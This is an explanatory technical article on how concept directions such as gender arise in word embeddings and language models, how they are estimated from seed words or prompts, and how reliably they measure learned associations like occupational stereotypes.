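# Finding Concept Subspaces in Embeddings and Probing the Associations Learned from Data

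## Embeddings, concept subspaces and implicit associations

A word embedding is a table that assigns a vector (a list of numbers) to every word in a vocabulary. A program computes the numbers from a large body of text, without a dictionary or human labels, and words with related meanings end up with similar vectors. Programmers use the vectors as input to software that ranks documents, classifies the sentiment of a review or parses a CV. Language models also contain embeddings, and other models assign vectors to whole texts or images.

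Directions in an embedding space often correspond to concepts. The usual example is gender, where the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen". Once researchers have a direction for a concept, they can measure how far the vectors for other words lie along it, including words like "nurse" or "architect" whose definitions don't specify a gender.

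The best-known case comes from an embedding of Google News articles, built with the program word2vec, which covers 3 million words and phrases in 300 dimensions. Take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman" and search for the nearest word, and the answer is "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, reported that the same arithmetic with "computer programmer" in place of "king" gives "homemaker", and that it matches father and doctor with mother and nurse. (The search skips the words of the question itself, so "computer programmer" could not have come back as the answer. This matters more than it may seem to.)

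An implicit association is one that can be read from the vectors although nobody stated it, programmed it or asked for it, such as the link between women and homemaking. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared these associations to the ones psychologists detect with the Implicit Association Test, which people hold but often do not report.

### Vectors, directions and subspaces

The geometry needs only a few operations. The inner product of two vectors, written u·v, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The length of a vector, ‖u‖, is the square root of u·u. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives the cosine:

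cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Many researchers first scale every word vector to length 1, which makes the inner product of two vectors equal to their cosine. This scaling discards the original lengths, which some measures keep on purpose. RIPA, for example, is the inner product of an unscaled word vector with a concept direction of length 1.

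A concept direction is a vector g of length 1. The projection of a word vector w onto it is (w·g)g, and the number w·g measures how far the word leans along g, with the sign giving the side. If g = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the word leans 0.6 along g, and the remainder, (0, 0.8), is at right angles to it. A concept may need more than one direction. A subspace B with k dimensions has k unit vectors b₁, …, bₖ at right angles to one another, and the projection of w onto B is the sum of the projections onto each:

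w_B = (w·b₁)b₁ + … + (w·bₖ)bₖ

The remainder, w − w_B, has no component in the subspace. If B captures a concept completely, the remainder should contain no information about that concept. This is a strong requirement, and much later work examines it.

Differences in similarity are more informative here than raw similarities. The vector for "nurse" is close to "woman", but it is also fairly close to "man", since all three words concern people. The difference nurse·woman − nurse·man equals nurse·(woman − man), so comparing a word's similarity to two poles is the same measurement, up to scale, as projecting it onto the direction between them.

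All of this assumes one vector per word. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) makes the standard distinction between static embeddings, where that assumption holds, and contextual ones such as those of the language model BERT, where a word usually has several vectors because its vector depends on the surrounding text. For example, "bank" has the same static vector whether it refers to a river or to money, but its contextual vector differs between a sentence about fishing and one about loans. The theory of why directions arise is much better developed for static embeddings, so it makes sense to begin with them.

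### What the training fits

Embedding programs work from co-occurrence, that is, from which words appear near which. The natural yardstick is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

The numerator is the probability of finding word w with c in its context, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the two words occurred independently. Suppose a corpus yields a million pairs of a word and a neighbour. "Nurse" is the word in 1,000 pairs, "she" is the neighbour in 10,000, and 30 pairs have both. Only 10 such pairs would be expected by chance, so the PMI is log 3, or about 1.1 in natural logarithms. A PMI of zero means the words occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means they do so less often. If two words never occur together, their PMI is log 0, or minus infinity, so people who work with PMI directly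 usually replace some or all of the low values with zero.

Skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), word2vec's most studied training method, learns to tell real word pairs from random ones without explicitly computing PMI. It slides a window over the text and pairs each word with its neighbours. Every vocabulary item has two vectors, one for when it is the central word (w) and one for when it is a neighbour (c). For each real pair, training raises σ(w·c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. It lowers the same quantity for k neighbours drawn at random.

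In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what the best solution to this task looks like. Fix one pair, and let A be the number of times it occurs, N the number of times chance predicts, and x the inner product w·c. The part of the training objective that involves x is

A log σ(x) + kN log σ(−x)

At the maximum the derivative vanishes, so A σ(−x) = kN σ(x). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, this gives eˣ = A/(kN), and hence

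w·c = log(A/N) − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

The inner product of a word vector and a context vector is thus the PMI of the two words, minus a constant. SGNS is called "implicit matrix factorisation" because it indirectly writes a table of these values, with a row per word and a column per neighbour, as the product of two much thinner tables.

The result holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions for every inner product to take its best value independently. Real embeddings have a few hundred dimensions for a few hundred thousand words, so some inner products must differ from their best values. Levy and Goldberg trained SGNS on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and found that with k = 5 the objective was 36% away from its optimum at 500 dimensions and 7% away at 1,000. Errors on frequent pairs raise the training loss more than errors on rare ones, so the vectors follow the statistics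 of common words more closely.

GloVe, the other widely used static method, starts from the counts openly. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, motivated it with the words "ice" and "steam". In their corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which relates to both, the ratio is 1.36, and for "fashion", which relates to neither, it is 0.96. Ratios separate the words that distinguish ice from steam from the words that do not, which raw probabilities do poorly. A ratio becomes a difference once one takes logarithms, and differences are what vector spaces represent well. So GloVe fits

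wᵢ·w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ = log Xᵢⱼ

where Xᵢⱼ counts how often word j occurs near word i, w̃ⱼ is a context vector, and the two b terms are adjustable constants for each word. The fit is by least squares, with less weight on pairs that occur fewer than 100 times. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) describes GloVe accordingly as a factorisation of the matrix of log counts. If the constants absorb how common each word is, what remains for the vectors is PMI again, up to a constant.

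The two programs therefore fit nearly the same thing despite looking quite different, which partly explains why their associations agree. Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupation words onto the line from "he" to "she" in both the Google News embedding and a GloVe embedding of crawled web pages, and the two rankings correlated at 0.81.

### First-order and second-order association

The PMI of "nurse" and "she" is a first-order association because it measures their co-occurrence. Second-order association links words that occur in similar contexts, even if they never occur together. A writer who has used "doctor" in a sentence has little reason to add "physician", but both words appear near "patient" and "hospital", which is enough to give them similar vectors.

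Embeddings contain information about both first-order and second-order association. The inner product of a word vector with a context vector approximates first-order association, as the derivation above shows. Most users discard the context vectors after training and compute cosines between word vectors, and those cosines reflect shared contexts. Most published measurements of bias in embeddings use this second-order association.

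Bolukbasi and colleagues regard that as an advantage. Writers mention gender when they find it surprising, so "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is more frequent than "male quarterback". Counting these pairs would suggest that nursing is more masculine than American football, but in the embedding, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male".

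The drawback is that a cosine does not show where an association came from. This is the main criticism in *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021): a measured bias may come from words that occur together in the text or from a chain of shared contexts, and the cosine does not distinguish the two. *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) instead averages a word's co-occurrence values with a list of words that define one pole, does the same for the other pole, and subtracts, so that contexts unrelated to either pole cancel out. There is some evidence that this helps. According to *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts*, a first-order metric built from skip-gram's word and context vectors together tracked employment data better than second-order metrics did. But direct co-occurrences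 are sparse, so a first-order measure needs longer word lists. The "male nurse" problem also remains. It is worst for adjacent words, and a wider window with pronouns in the list should reduce it, though how much has to be tested on each corpus.

### Why a concept gets a direction

Embeddings factorise PMI, but this alone does not explain why gender should lie along a line. PMI is a table of numbers for pairs of words, and in principle those numbers could follow any pattern.

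Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, present a simple model in which the line must appear. The model represents each word as a list of binary attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not royal, each coded +1 or −1. The attributes affect co-occurrence independently, so how often two words co-occur, relative to chance, is the product of one factor per attribute. For an attribute whose two values are equally common, the factor is 1 + s if the words share the value and 1 − s if they differ, where s is the attribute's strength, between 0 and 1.

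If s = 0.5 for gender, words of the same gender co-occur 1.5 times as often as chance predicts, and words of opposite gender 0.5 times as often. For royalty, an illustrative value of s = 0.6 gives factors of 1.6 and 0.4. Four words cover all the combinations of the two attributes. "King" and "woman" differ in both, so they co-occur at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 times the chance rate. The same multiplication gives the rest of the table.

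| Rate relative to chance | near "man" | near "woman" | near "king" | near "queen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| woman | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| king | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| queen | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The ratio of the "woman" column to the "man" column is 2.4/0.8 = 3 for the word "woman" and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for "queen". Any other feminine word would also give 3, whatever its other attributes, because every factor except gender cancels. In PMI terms, the difference between the two contexts is log 3 for every feminine word and −log 3 for every masculine word. The difference between the context vectors of "woman" and "man" is therefore a direction along which the whole vocabulary splits by gender.

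The parallelogram also follows. Moving from "man" to "woman" changes the four PMI values by −log 3, +log 3, −log 3 and +log 3, and so does moving from "king" to "queen". The vector king − man + woman − queen has zero inner product with every context vector because the PMI values cancel. The constant log k also cancels, since it is added twice and subtracted twice. If the context vectors span the embedding space, only the zero vector has zero inner product with all of them, so king − man + woman equals queen exactly.

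The analogy holds because of the logarithm. In the raw table, the step from "man" to "woman" is (−1.6, +1.6, −0.4, +0.4), but the step from "king" to "queen" is (−0.4, +0.4, −1.6, +1.6). The effects of independent attributes multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute. With d attributes, the table of logarithms has rank at most d + 1, so d + 1 dimensions can hold it without loss. Korchinski and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia and found that vectors computed from log co-occurrence solved analogies better than vectors computed from the raw ratios, and continued to do so as the number of dimensions grew.

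The model has no partly feminine words, but its arithmetic suggests how implicit associations arise. Suppose "nurse" co-occurs with feminine words at 1.2 times the chance rate and with masculine words at 0.8 times. Its gap between the "woman" and "man" contexts is then log 1.5, a little over a third of the gap for "queen". "Nurse" will lean towards the feminine side by about that proportion, although its meaning includes no gender attribute. The training procedure receives only the counts, so it cannot distinguish a word's definition from writers' habits.

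Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the difference vectors of actual gender pairs are not parallel, although the model predicts the same vector for every pair of words that differ only in gender. They explained that different pairs carry different associations, some words have extra senses (as when a law "grandfathers" an old regulation), and any finite corpus has noise in its counts. They therefore combined ten gender pairs instead of relying on one. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that multiple senses are a problem for the model, and add that some attributes are nested inside others, which a list of independent binary attributes cannot express.

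### Deleting the evidence

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested whether the gender direction comes from sentences that contain both words of a pair, such as "the king and queen". For each kind of relation, they took a web corpus of about 3 billion words, removed every sentence containing a known pair, retrained word2vec from scratch and ran the analogies again. For family relations, which include king–queen and man–woman, this meant deleting about 450,000 sentences, and accuracy fell from 91.1% to 85.0%.

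They then deleted every sentence containing any two words from the relation's vocabulary, including sentences with "king" and "woman". This removed 2.8 million sentences, after which accuracy was 69.8%.

| Accuracy on analogies | Full corpus | Defining pairs deleted | Any two relation words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family relations, web corpus | 91.1% | 85.0% | 69.8% |
| Average of six relations, web corpus | 51.9% | 43.7% | 41.2% |
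| Family relations, Wikipedia | 78.1% | 73.3% | 72.3% |
| Average of six relations, Wikipedia | 59.0% | 52.0% | 52.5% |

Accuracy fell more for some relations, such as world capitals and their countries, where it dropped from 49.4% to 31.3% in the web corpus. All these figures come from tests that used the standard rule that the search may not return a word from the question, which makes analogies easier. But the rule applied both before and after the deletions, so it cannot explain why so much of the accuracy remained.

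The binary-attribute model predicts this. In a vocabulary of 2ᵈ words, the pairs that differ only in gender fill about 2ᵈ of the roughly 4ᵈ cells in the PMI table. Korchinski and colleagues show that blanking these cells changes the table by an amount of order √2ᵈ, while the components that encode the attributes have size of order 2ᵈ, so the change becomes negligible as d grows. The gender direction depends on thousands of words, including "king" and "queen", that each occur slightly more often near feminine or masculine words. Filtering the training text to delete sentences that openly state an association may therefore do very little to remove the association itself.

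### Circles, hierarchies and language models

The model represents gender with two values, which fit on a line, but other concepts have different shapes. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied concepts with a continuous scale. They observed that how often two months co-occur depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and proved that under this symmetry the month vectors must trace a circle. Years of history trace an open curve, and places form something like a map. The predicted shapes matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, text embedding models and the internal vectors of large language models.

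They also removed all month–month co-occurrences from the Wikipedia statistics. Embeddings of 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order (excluding "May", which is also a verb). The order can be recovered because words such as "ski" and "beach" are also seasonal. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore it, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

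*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) studies nested categories using WordNet, a database that records which words name kinds of which other things. Words closer together in this hierarchy co-occur more often. Nava and Wyart derive from this that the strongest directions among the word vectors should separate broad categories, such as plants and animals, while weaker directions should separate finer ones, such as birds and fish. They found this pattern in embeddings computed from co-occurrence and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. Unembedding vectors are the fixed vectors, one per vocabulary item, that a language model uses to score candidates for the next word. The match was much closer than with shuffled labels.

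Park and colleagues had earlier explained such geometry by its usefulness, arguing that a model needs separate directions for the two levels of the hierarchy to change "bird" to "fish" without disturbing "animal". Nava and Wyart reproduced the nearly perpendicular directions from co-occurrence statistics alone, so the pattern by itself is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies. The organisation may still be useful, as Nava and Wyart acknowledge.

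One direction is not always enough to represent a concept. A circle needs a plane, and a field like occupation, with its sectors and specialities, probably needs more dimensions. It is less clear how far the theory applies to language models. The proofs concern word embeddings, and Gemma's unembedding vectors are static, like those of word2vec. Inside a language model, the vectors also depend on context. For example, Karkada and colleagues show that the vectors for the months get closer to a circle from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. No one has yet derived this from the training of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

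### Three questions for any association

Someone might find a gender direction and see that "homemaker" lies toward one end of it. Before drawing conclusions about the text, the model or society, they should ask whether the measurement produced the association, whether training strengthened it, and whether it is true of the world.

The Google News analogy shows why the measurement comes first. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, removed the rule that stops the search from returning a word from the question. The answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". The original rule had excluded "computer programmer", the one answer free of stereotype, so its absence was not evidence of bias. An association that appears in the results but not in the data is a measurement artefact. The new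 answer does not show that the embedding is free of bias, because without the rule the search tends to return a word from the question whatever the subject, and accuracy on ordinary analogies falls from 74% to 21%. Nissim and colleagues hold that embeddings do encode human biases but that analogies are a poor way to find them.

If the association survives, it may still be stronger in the vectors than in the text they came from, which is amplification. Fitting a huge table into a few hundred dimensions must distort it, and the distortion could strengthen or weaken the association. Bolukbasi and colleagues warned that embeddings can amplify stereotypes, but their example concerned software that uses the vectors, a hypothetical search engine that ranks a computer science student called John above an otherwise identical one called Mary. Finding out whether training itself strengthened an association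 requires measuring it on the same scale in the text and the vectors. If "nurse" favours feminine contexts by 1.5 to 1 in the corpus and the vectors imply 2 to 1, training has strengthened the association.

An association in an embedding may not be true of the world, because a corpus records what people chose to write down. In the Google News embedding, the occupations that lean furthest towards "she" are homemaker, nurse and receptionist. The embedding's ranking of occupations correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of which jobs are stereotypically male or female, which is evidence that the ranking agrees with stereotypes. Checking whether it also agrees with who holds these jobs would require employment figures, and even a close match would not settle whether a program that sorts job applications should use the association.

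## Choosing the words or texts that define the concept

To measure how far "nurse" leans towards one gender, a researcher first needs to compute a direction for gender from examples. These examples, called the seed set, may be words, word pairs or whole texts. Only the seed set specifies the intended concept, so the direction also reflects anything else the examples have in common.

Papers often do not explain how they chose their seed words. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused sets from earlier work, and seven took words from the corpus under study. Other sources included psychological tests, dictionaries, crowd workers and government statistics. Some sets included words that partly determined the result. For example, a set for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", which guarantees some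 association between domestic work and women.

The choice of words can change a study's conclusion. Antoniak and Mimno showed this with a hypothetical study of whether book reviewers portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained embeddings on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, then measured how close each of six published word lists for women was to a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results for romance but very different ones for history and biography, so the apparent gap between the genres depended on the list. One of the lists consisted of words like "baker", "counselor", "nanny" and "socialite". Using it to define women and then measuring the gender of occupations would be circular, because the list already includes occupations.

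### Ten pairs for gender

Word pairs are the most common seeds for gender because the two words share most of their meaning, and subtracting one vector from the other removes what they share. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested their ten pairs on two lists of words from crowd workers, one of words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear", and one of words that reflect stereotypes, such as "sewing" and "football". From each list they kept the 50 female and 50 male words that workers had suggested most often. They then used each pair as a classifier. The pair she–he, for example, labels a word female if its vector is closer to "she" than to "he".

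| Pair | Correct on definitional words | Correct on stereotypical words |
|---|---|---|
| herself–himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter–son | 93% | 91% |
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| woman–man | 90% | 83% |
| girl–boy | 90% | 86% |
| gal–guy | 85% | 85% |
| her–his | 84% | 87% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |

With 100 words per list, differences of two or three points could easily be chance, but the gap between 92% and 75% is too large for that. The Mary–John direction also does much better on stereotypes than on definitions. A direction built from names probably captures more of what people write about women and men and less of what the words "woman" and "man" mean. That may suit some purposes, but a researcher who wants to find stereotypes should be wary of a direction that already contains them.

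The pairs give different directions partly because some words have extra senses. "Man" is also an exclamation, a verb (to man a station) and a word for people in general, so Bolukbasi and colleagues preferred she–he when they needed a single pair. "Her" corresponds to both "his" and "him", so her–his is not an exact grammatical pair. "Female" and "male" both lie on the female side of the gender direction, perhaps because of phrases like "male nurse".

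### How much the pairs disagree

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, used the same ten pairs and the same Google News embedding to test whether the pairs agree on which gender each of 320 professions leans towards. Fleiss' kappa (0 when agreement is no better than chance, 1 when it is perfect) was 0.45 for the difference between two cosines, 0.42 for RIPA, and only 0.29 for a measure that counts how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean each way. On the first two measures, only about a quarter of the professions kept the same sign across all ten pairs. By RIPA, for example, "surgeon" is male according to she–he and female according to woman–man.

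Tiny changes can lower kappa by flipping the sign of scores near zero. But about two-thirds of the switches from one pair to another moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation of the scores across the vocabulary.

The angles between the difference vectors make this less surprising. Zhang and colleagues found that the ten difference vectors have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, while differences between random words average 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the pairs clearly have something in common. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two axes 60 degrees apart give opposite signs to a third of randomly oriented vectors. The angle alone would therefore produce a kappa of about 0.33, slightly below the observed 0.42 and 0.45.

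Combining pairs helps. Suppose each difference vector, scaled to length 1, consists of a part that all the pairs share and a remainder unrelated to the other remainders. If the average cosine between pairs is ρ, the average of n pairs has this cosine with the shared direction:

√( nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

With ρ = 0.5, a single pair has a cosine of 0.71 with the shared direction, three pairs reach 0.87 and ten reach 0.95. After that, more pairs of the same kind add little.

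The weak point is the assumption that the remainders are unrelated. If half the pairs are family words, whatever is particular to families accumulates along with gender. A result from Zhang and colleagues fits this worry. They tested whether each word pair put 58 trait words, such as "assertive" and "compassionate", on the expected side. The words came from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 questionnaire about socially desirable masculine and feminine traits. Using the difference of cosines, mother–father did best, with a kappa of 0.45, while woman–man scored 0.07, hardly better than chance. The traits may have more to do with being a parent than with being a man or a woman.

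Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, later tested 23 gender pairs and found that scores were mostly consistent across them, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.7, the usual threshold. But alpha rises with the number of pairs. If the scores from each pair have equal variance, alpha equals the expression under the square root above, where ρ is now the average correlation between the scores from different pairs. With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only 0.09 is enough to reach 0.7. The two studies are therefore compatible, because a score averaged over many pairs can be stable even when the individual pairs often contradict each other.

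### Unpaired lists and personal names

Many concepts have no natural pairs. A researcher can then take two lists, average each and subtract. Pairing makes no difference to this calculation, because the difference between two averages equals the average of the pair differences, however one matches up the words:

mean(A) − mean(B) = (1/n) · Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

Pairing does matter for principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors, here the differences between paired words, varies most. If "woman" is matched with "he", their difference includes the contrast between a noun and a pronoun as well as gender. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the gender pairs in an embedding of *New York Times* articles, the single dominant direction disappeared. But shuffling pairs for social class, such as richest–poorest, produced a direction that explained more of the variation than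 the proper pairs did. A dominant direction is therefore weak evidence that the seed words are well chosen.

The two lists also need to differ enough for any method to find the contrast between them. Antoniak and Mimno generated random seed sets and found that the more similar two sets were, the less of the variation a single direction explained (a correlation of −0.67). They also ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction between two published lists and compared the lists' average ranks, scaling the gap from 0 to 1. Lists of female and male relatives scored 0.91. A list containing "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" and one containing "countryman", "fraternal" and "wizards" scored 0.38. A list of Black Americans' surnames and one of white Americans' surnames scored 0.05, which is unsurprising because both contained "Harris" and "Robinson".

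First names work better for gender. Dev (2020), in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations*, took the ten most common unambiguous names for each gender, leaving out names like "Hope" that are also ordinary words, and subtracted one group's average vector from the other's. In a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia, the resulting direction had an inner product of 0.81 with the one from gendered word pairs, an angle of about 36 degrees. Dev found that names also carry associations with race, nationality and age. This makes them useful for concepts such as ethnicity and age, where word pairs are scarce, but it can also distort a gender direction. For example, a direction computed from mostly old-fashioned women's names and modern men's names would partly measure age.

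### Sentences and prompts

A contextual model needs texts as seeds. The closest equivalent of a word pair is two sentences that differ in one word, such as "The woman bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel". *OSCAR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020) generated such sentences from templates, with 27 verbs and 184 objects, to test whether models still draw valid conclusions about gender, such as that a lady who bought a bagel is a woman. These templates are also good for making seeds, because only the changed word makes the vectors of the two sentences differ, and averaging over many verbs and objects reduces the influence of any particular sentence.

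The usual recipe subtracts the average internal vector for one set of prompts from the average for the other:

δ = mean h(x⁺) − mean h(x⁻)

Here h(x) is the vector at a chosen layer of the model for the prompt x, and x⁺ and x⁻ are prompts with and without the concept. Researchers often use δ for steering, which means adding it to the model's internal vectors to see how the output changes. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the two sets of prompts often also differ in length, syntax, answer format or task, and that δ may then encode those differences. For example, in one pair from *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), the formal prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance, and the informal one asks for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The prompts differ in medium and recipient as well as formality, so a direction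 drawn from such pairs alone could be a direction for email.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how much the prompt format affects the resulting direction. They tested Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour. Each question had one answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not. For each set they built directions from seven prompt formats, which varied in whether the prompt already contained the answer, began with an instruction or included five worked examples. Directions built from the same questions in different formats had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86.

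With more examples, each format converges on its own direction, so the differences between formats remain. With 5 to 30 examples, a format's direction varied considerably from one random sample to the next, but with 200 to 500 the cosine similarity between directions from different samples exceeded 0.99. All seven formats moved the answers the intended way on average, and none clearly beat the others, so successful steering does not identify one direction as the true one. About a third of the individual answers still moved the wrong way.

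Agreement among the examples did predict success. Steering had larger effects and backfired less often when the differences between paired vectors pointed in similar directions. A researcher can compute this agreement before steering, using the same cosine measure as for the gender pairs but applying it to texts.

Recent work generally uses many pairs per concept. *Steering by Influence* (2026) computes its direction from gradients (how the model's parameters would have to change to make a text more likely). Because a direction computed from a single example would also reflect that example's wording, it averages over many contrasting examples, scaling each contribution to length 1 so that no example dominates by size. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a weighted difference of averages, because a plain one gives every pair equal weight and ignores neutral texts.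 For *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 64 pairs of passages for each of 58 concepts. The researchers left out one concept, xylophones, because adding its direction did not make the model talk about xylophones. Having a model write the seeds makes large sets easy to produce, but any stylistic habit that separates its two kinds of passage would also end up in the direction.

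### Occupations

Occupations form many classes, and "plumber" has no opposite, so one solution is to compare each item with a baseline. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does this for 500 concepts. It takes a model's internal vector for the prompt "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracts the average over 100 unrelated common nouns. For "plumber", this leaves everything that distinguishes plumbers from tables and rivers, including that they are people with jobs. Subtracting the average of other occupations instead would leave what is specific to plumbing.

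For occupation as a whole, Dev and colleagues used the first principal component of a list of occupation words. If the list's average is subtracted first, this component is the axis along which jobs differ most, which could be status or sector. Without that step, it usually lies close to what the jobs have in common. These are different concepts, though either could be a reasonable meaning of "occupation".

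The word lists need checking. Bolukbasi and colleagues used 327 occupation words, and later studies have reused most of them. The words at the extremes of the gender direction include "socialite", "protege" and "warrior", which are not really occupations. The list also contains titles that are gendered by definition. The researchers left words like "businesswoman" out of their ranking by gender, but "waitress" and "businessman" appear in another ranking they made from the list. If such titles stay in, a direction for occupations will contain gender by construction, and an average over the list will mix gender that is part of a word's definition with gender stereotypes. Putting these titles in a separate list is safer, and that list can be used to check that the gender direction works.

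Government statistics are another source of job titles, and they include employment figures that researchers can use for comparison later. Antoniak and Mimno point out that these lists are mostly American, while the people who wrote a corpus such as Wikipedia need not be. Biographies provide labelled texts, since they usually state what the person does, but they are also full of names and pronouns that indicate gender. If most of the nurses in a collection are women and most of the surgeons are men, the difference between the two groups of texts will include gender, unless the researcher balances women and men within each occupation.

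### Checking a seed set

The following procedure combines the checks from these studies. The expected values in steps 4 and 5 are for gender pairs in a static embedding and will differ for other concepts.

1. Define the concept in a sentence and draft more items than the final set needs, noting the source and the reason for each. Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full seed list for one of the papers they surveyed, and found contradictory versions for others.

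2. Remove ambiguous and rare items. Du and colleagues retrained embeddings 32 times with different random starting values. In the full vocabulary, words with poorly repeatable gender scores were about ten times as common as among the 10,000 most frequent words. Singular pairs such as boy–girl also gave more repeatable scores than plural ones.

3. Match the two sides for frequency, part of speech and capitalisation, and for length and format if the seeds are texts. Capitals matter more than one would expect: Zhang and colleagues found almost no agreement between gal–guy and Gal–Guy on which way professions lean (a kappa of 0.03). Unequal frequencies can distort association scores, and a determined researcher can even pick words that produce a desired result.

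4. Scale each pair difference to length 1 and compute the cosines between them. An average near 0.5 is good for gender, and one near zero means that the pairs have no common direction.

5. Leave out each pair in turn, compute the direction from the rest and take its cosine with the missing pair. For ten pairs with an average cosine of 0.5, the result should be about 0.67. A pair far below the others probably has another sense or connotation. Leaving the pair out is essential, because ten completely unrelated differences would each have a cosine of about 0.32 with their own average.

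6. Run the same computation on random pairs of similar frequency, and on pairs with only one relevant word. Dev tried pairs such as chair–woman and still found one direction that stood out, though less sharply than with real gender pairs. Pairs of two random words showed no such direction. A seed set should beat the half-relevant pairs as well as the random ones.

7. Hold some items back and test whether the direction classifies them correctly, as in the crowd test of the ten pairs. For prompts, the held-out items should include new topics and genres. The words whose associations are under study must play no part in choosing the seeds. A researcher who drops woman–man because it makes "surgeon" female has decided the answer in advance.

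## Estimating the subspace

An estimator turns the vectors of a seed set into a direction or a subspace. Different estimators can give very different results on the same seeds, because some capture how the group averages differ and others find the direction that best separates the groups. These directions coincide if the vectors within each group spread equally in every direction, but vectors in real embeddings don't.

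### One pair, or two averages

The simplest estimate takes the vectors a and b of one pair and scales their difference to length 1:

g = (a − b) / ‖a − b‖

It assumes that the two words differ only in the concept. Since that is rarely true, most researchers average. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average vectors of the two groups of seeds, the difference in means is

g = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

The groups need not be equal in size. Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization*, found this direction more reliable than the weights of a linear classifier or the first principal component of the two pooled word lists. That component could just as well be the contrast between nouns and pronouns.

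A few extreme vectors can pull an average away from the rest of its group. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) considers replacing each average with a Tukey median, a point chosen so that every plane through it leaves as many vectors as possible on both sides. The paper proves that the resulting direction is close to the best possible in the worst case. But exact Tukey medians take a great deal of computation in 300 dimensions, so it recommends averages in practice.

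### Principal components of pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues combined their ten gender pairs by principal component analysis (PCA). They subtracted from each word the average of its own pair, and then looked for the directions in which the results varied most. If Dᵢ is the i-th pair and μᵢ its average, the calculation is

C = Σᵢ Σ_{w in Dᵢ} (w − μᵢ)(w − μᵢ)ᵀ / |Dᵢ|

The subspace is spanned by the k eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues. Dᵢ can also be a set of three or more words, so the method extends to concepts with more than two categories, such as religion.

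For pairs the formula simplifies. If dᵢ is the difference between the two words, they lie at +dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2 from their average, and

C = ¼ Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ

Centring each pair on its own mean is the same as running PCA on the pair differences without centring them. A common mistake is to give the differences to standard PCA software, which usually subtracts the mean of its input rows. This removes the average difference, which is the best estimate of the concept, and the software returns the direction in which the differences vary most around that average. One fix is to include each difference twice, once with its sign reversed, so that the mean is already zero.

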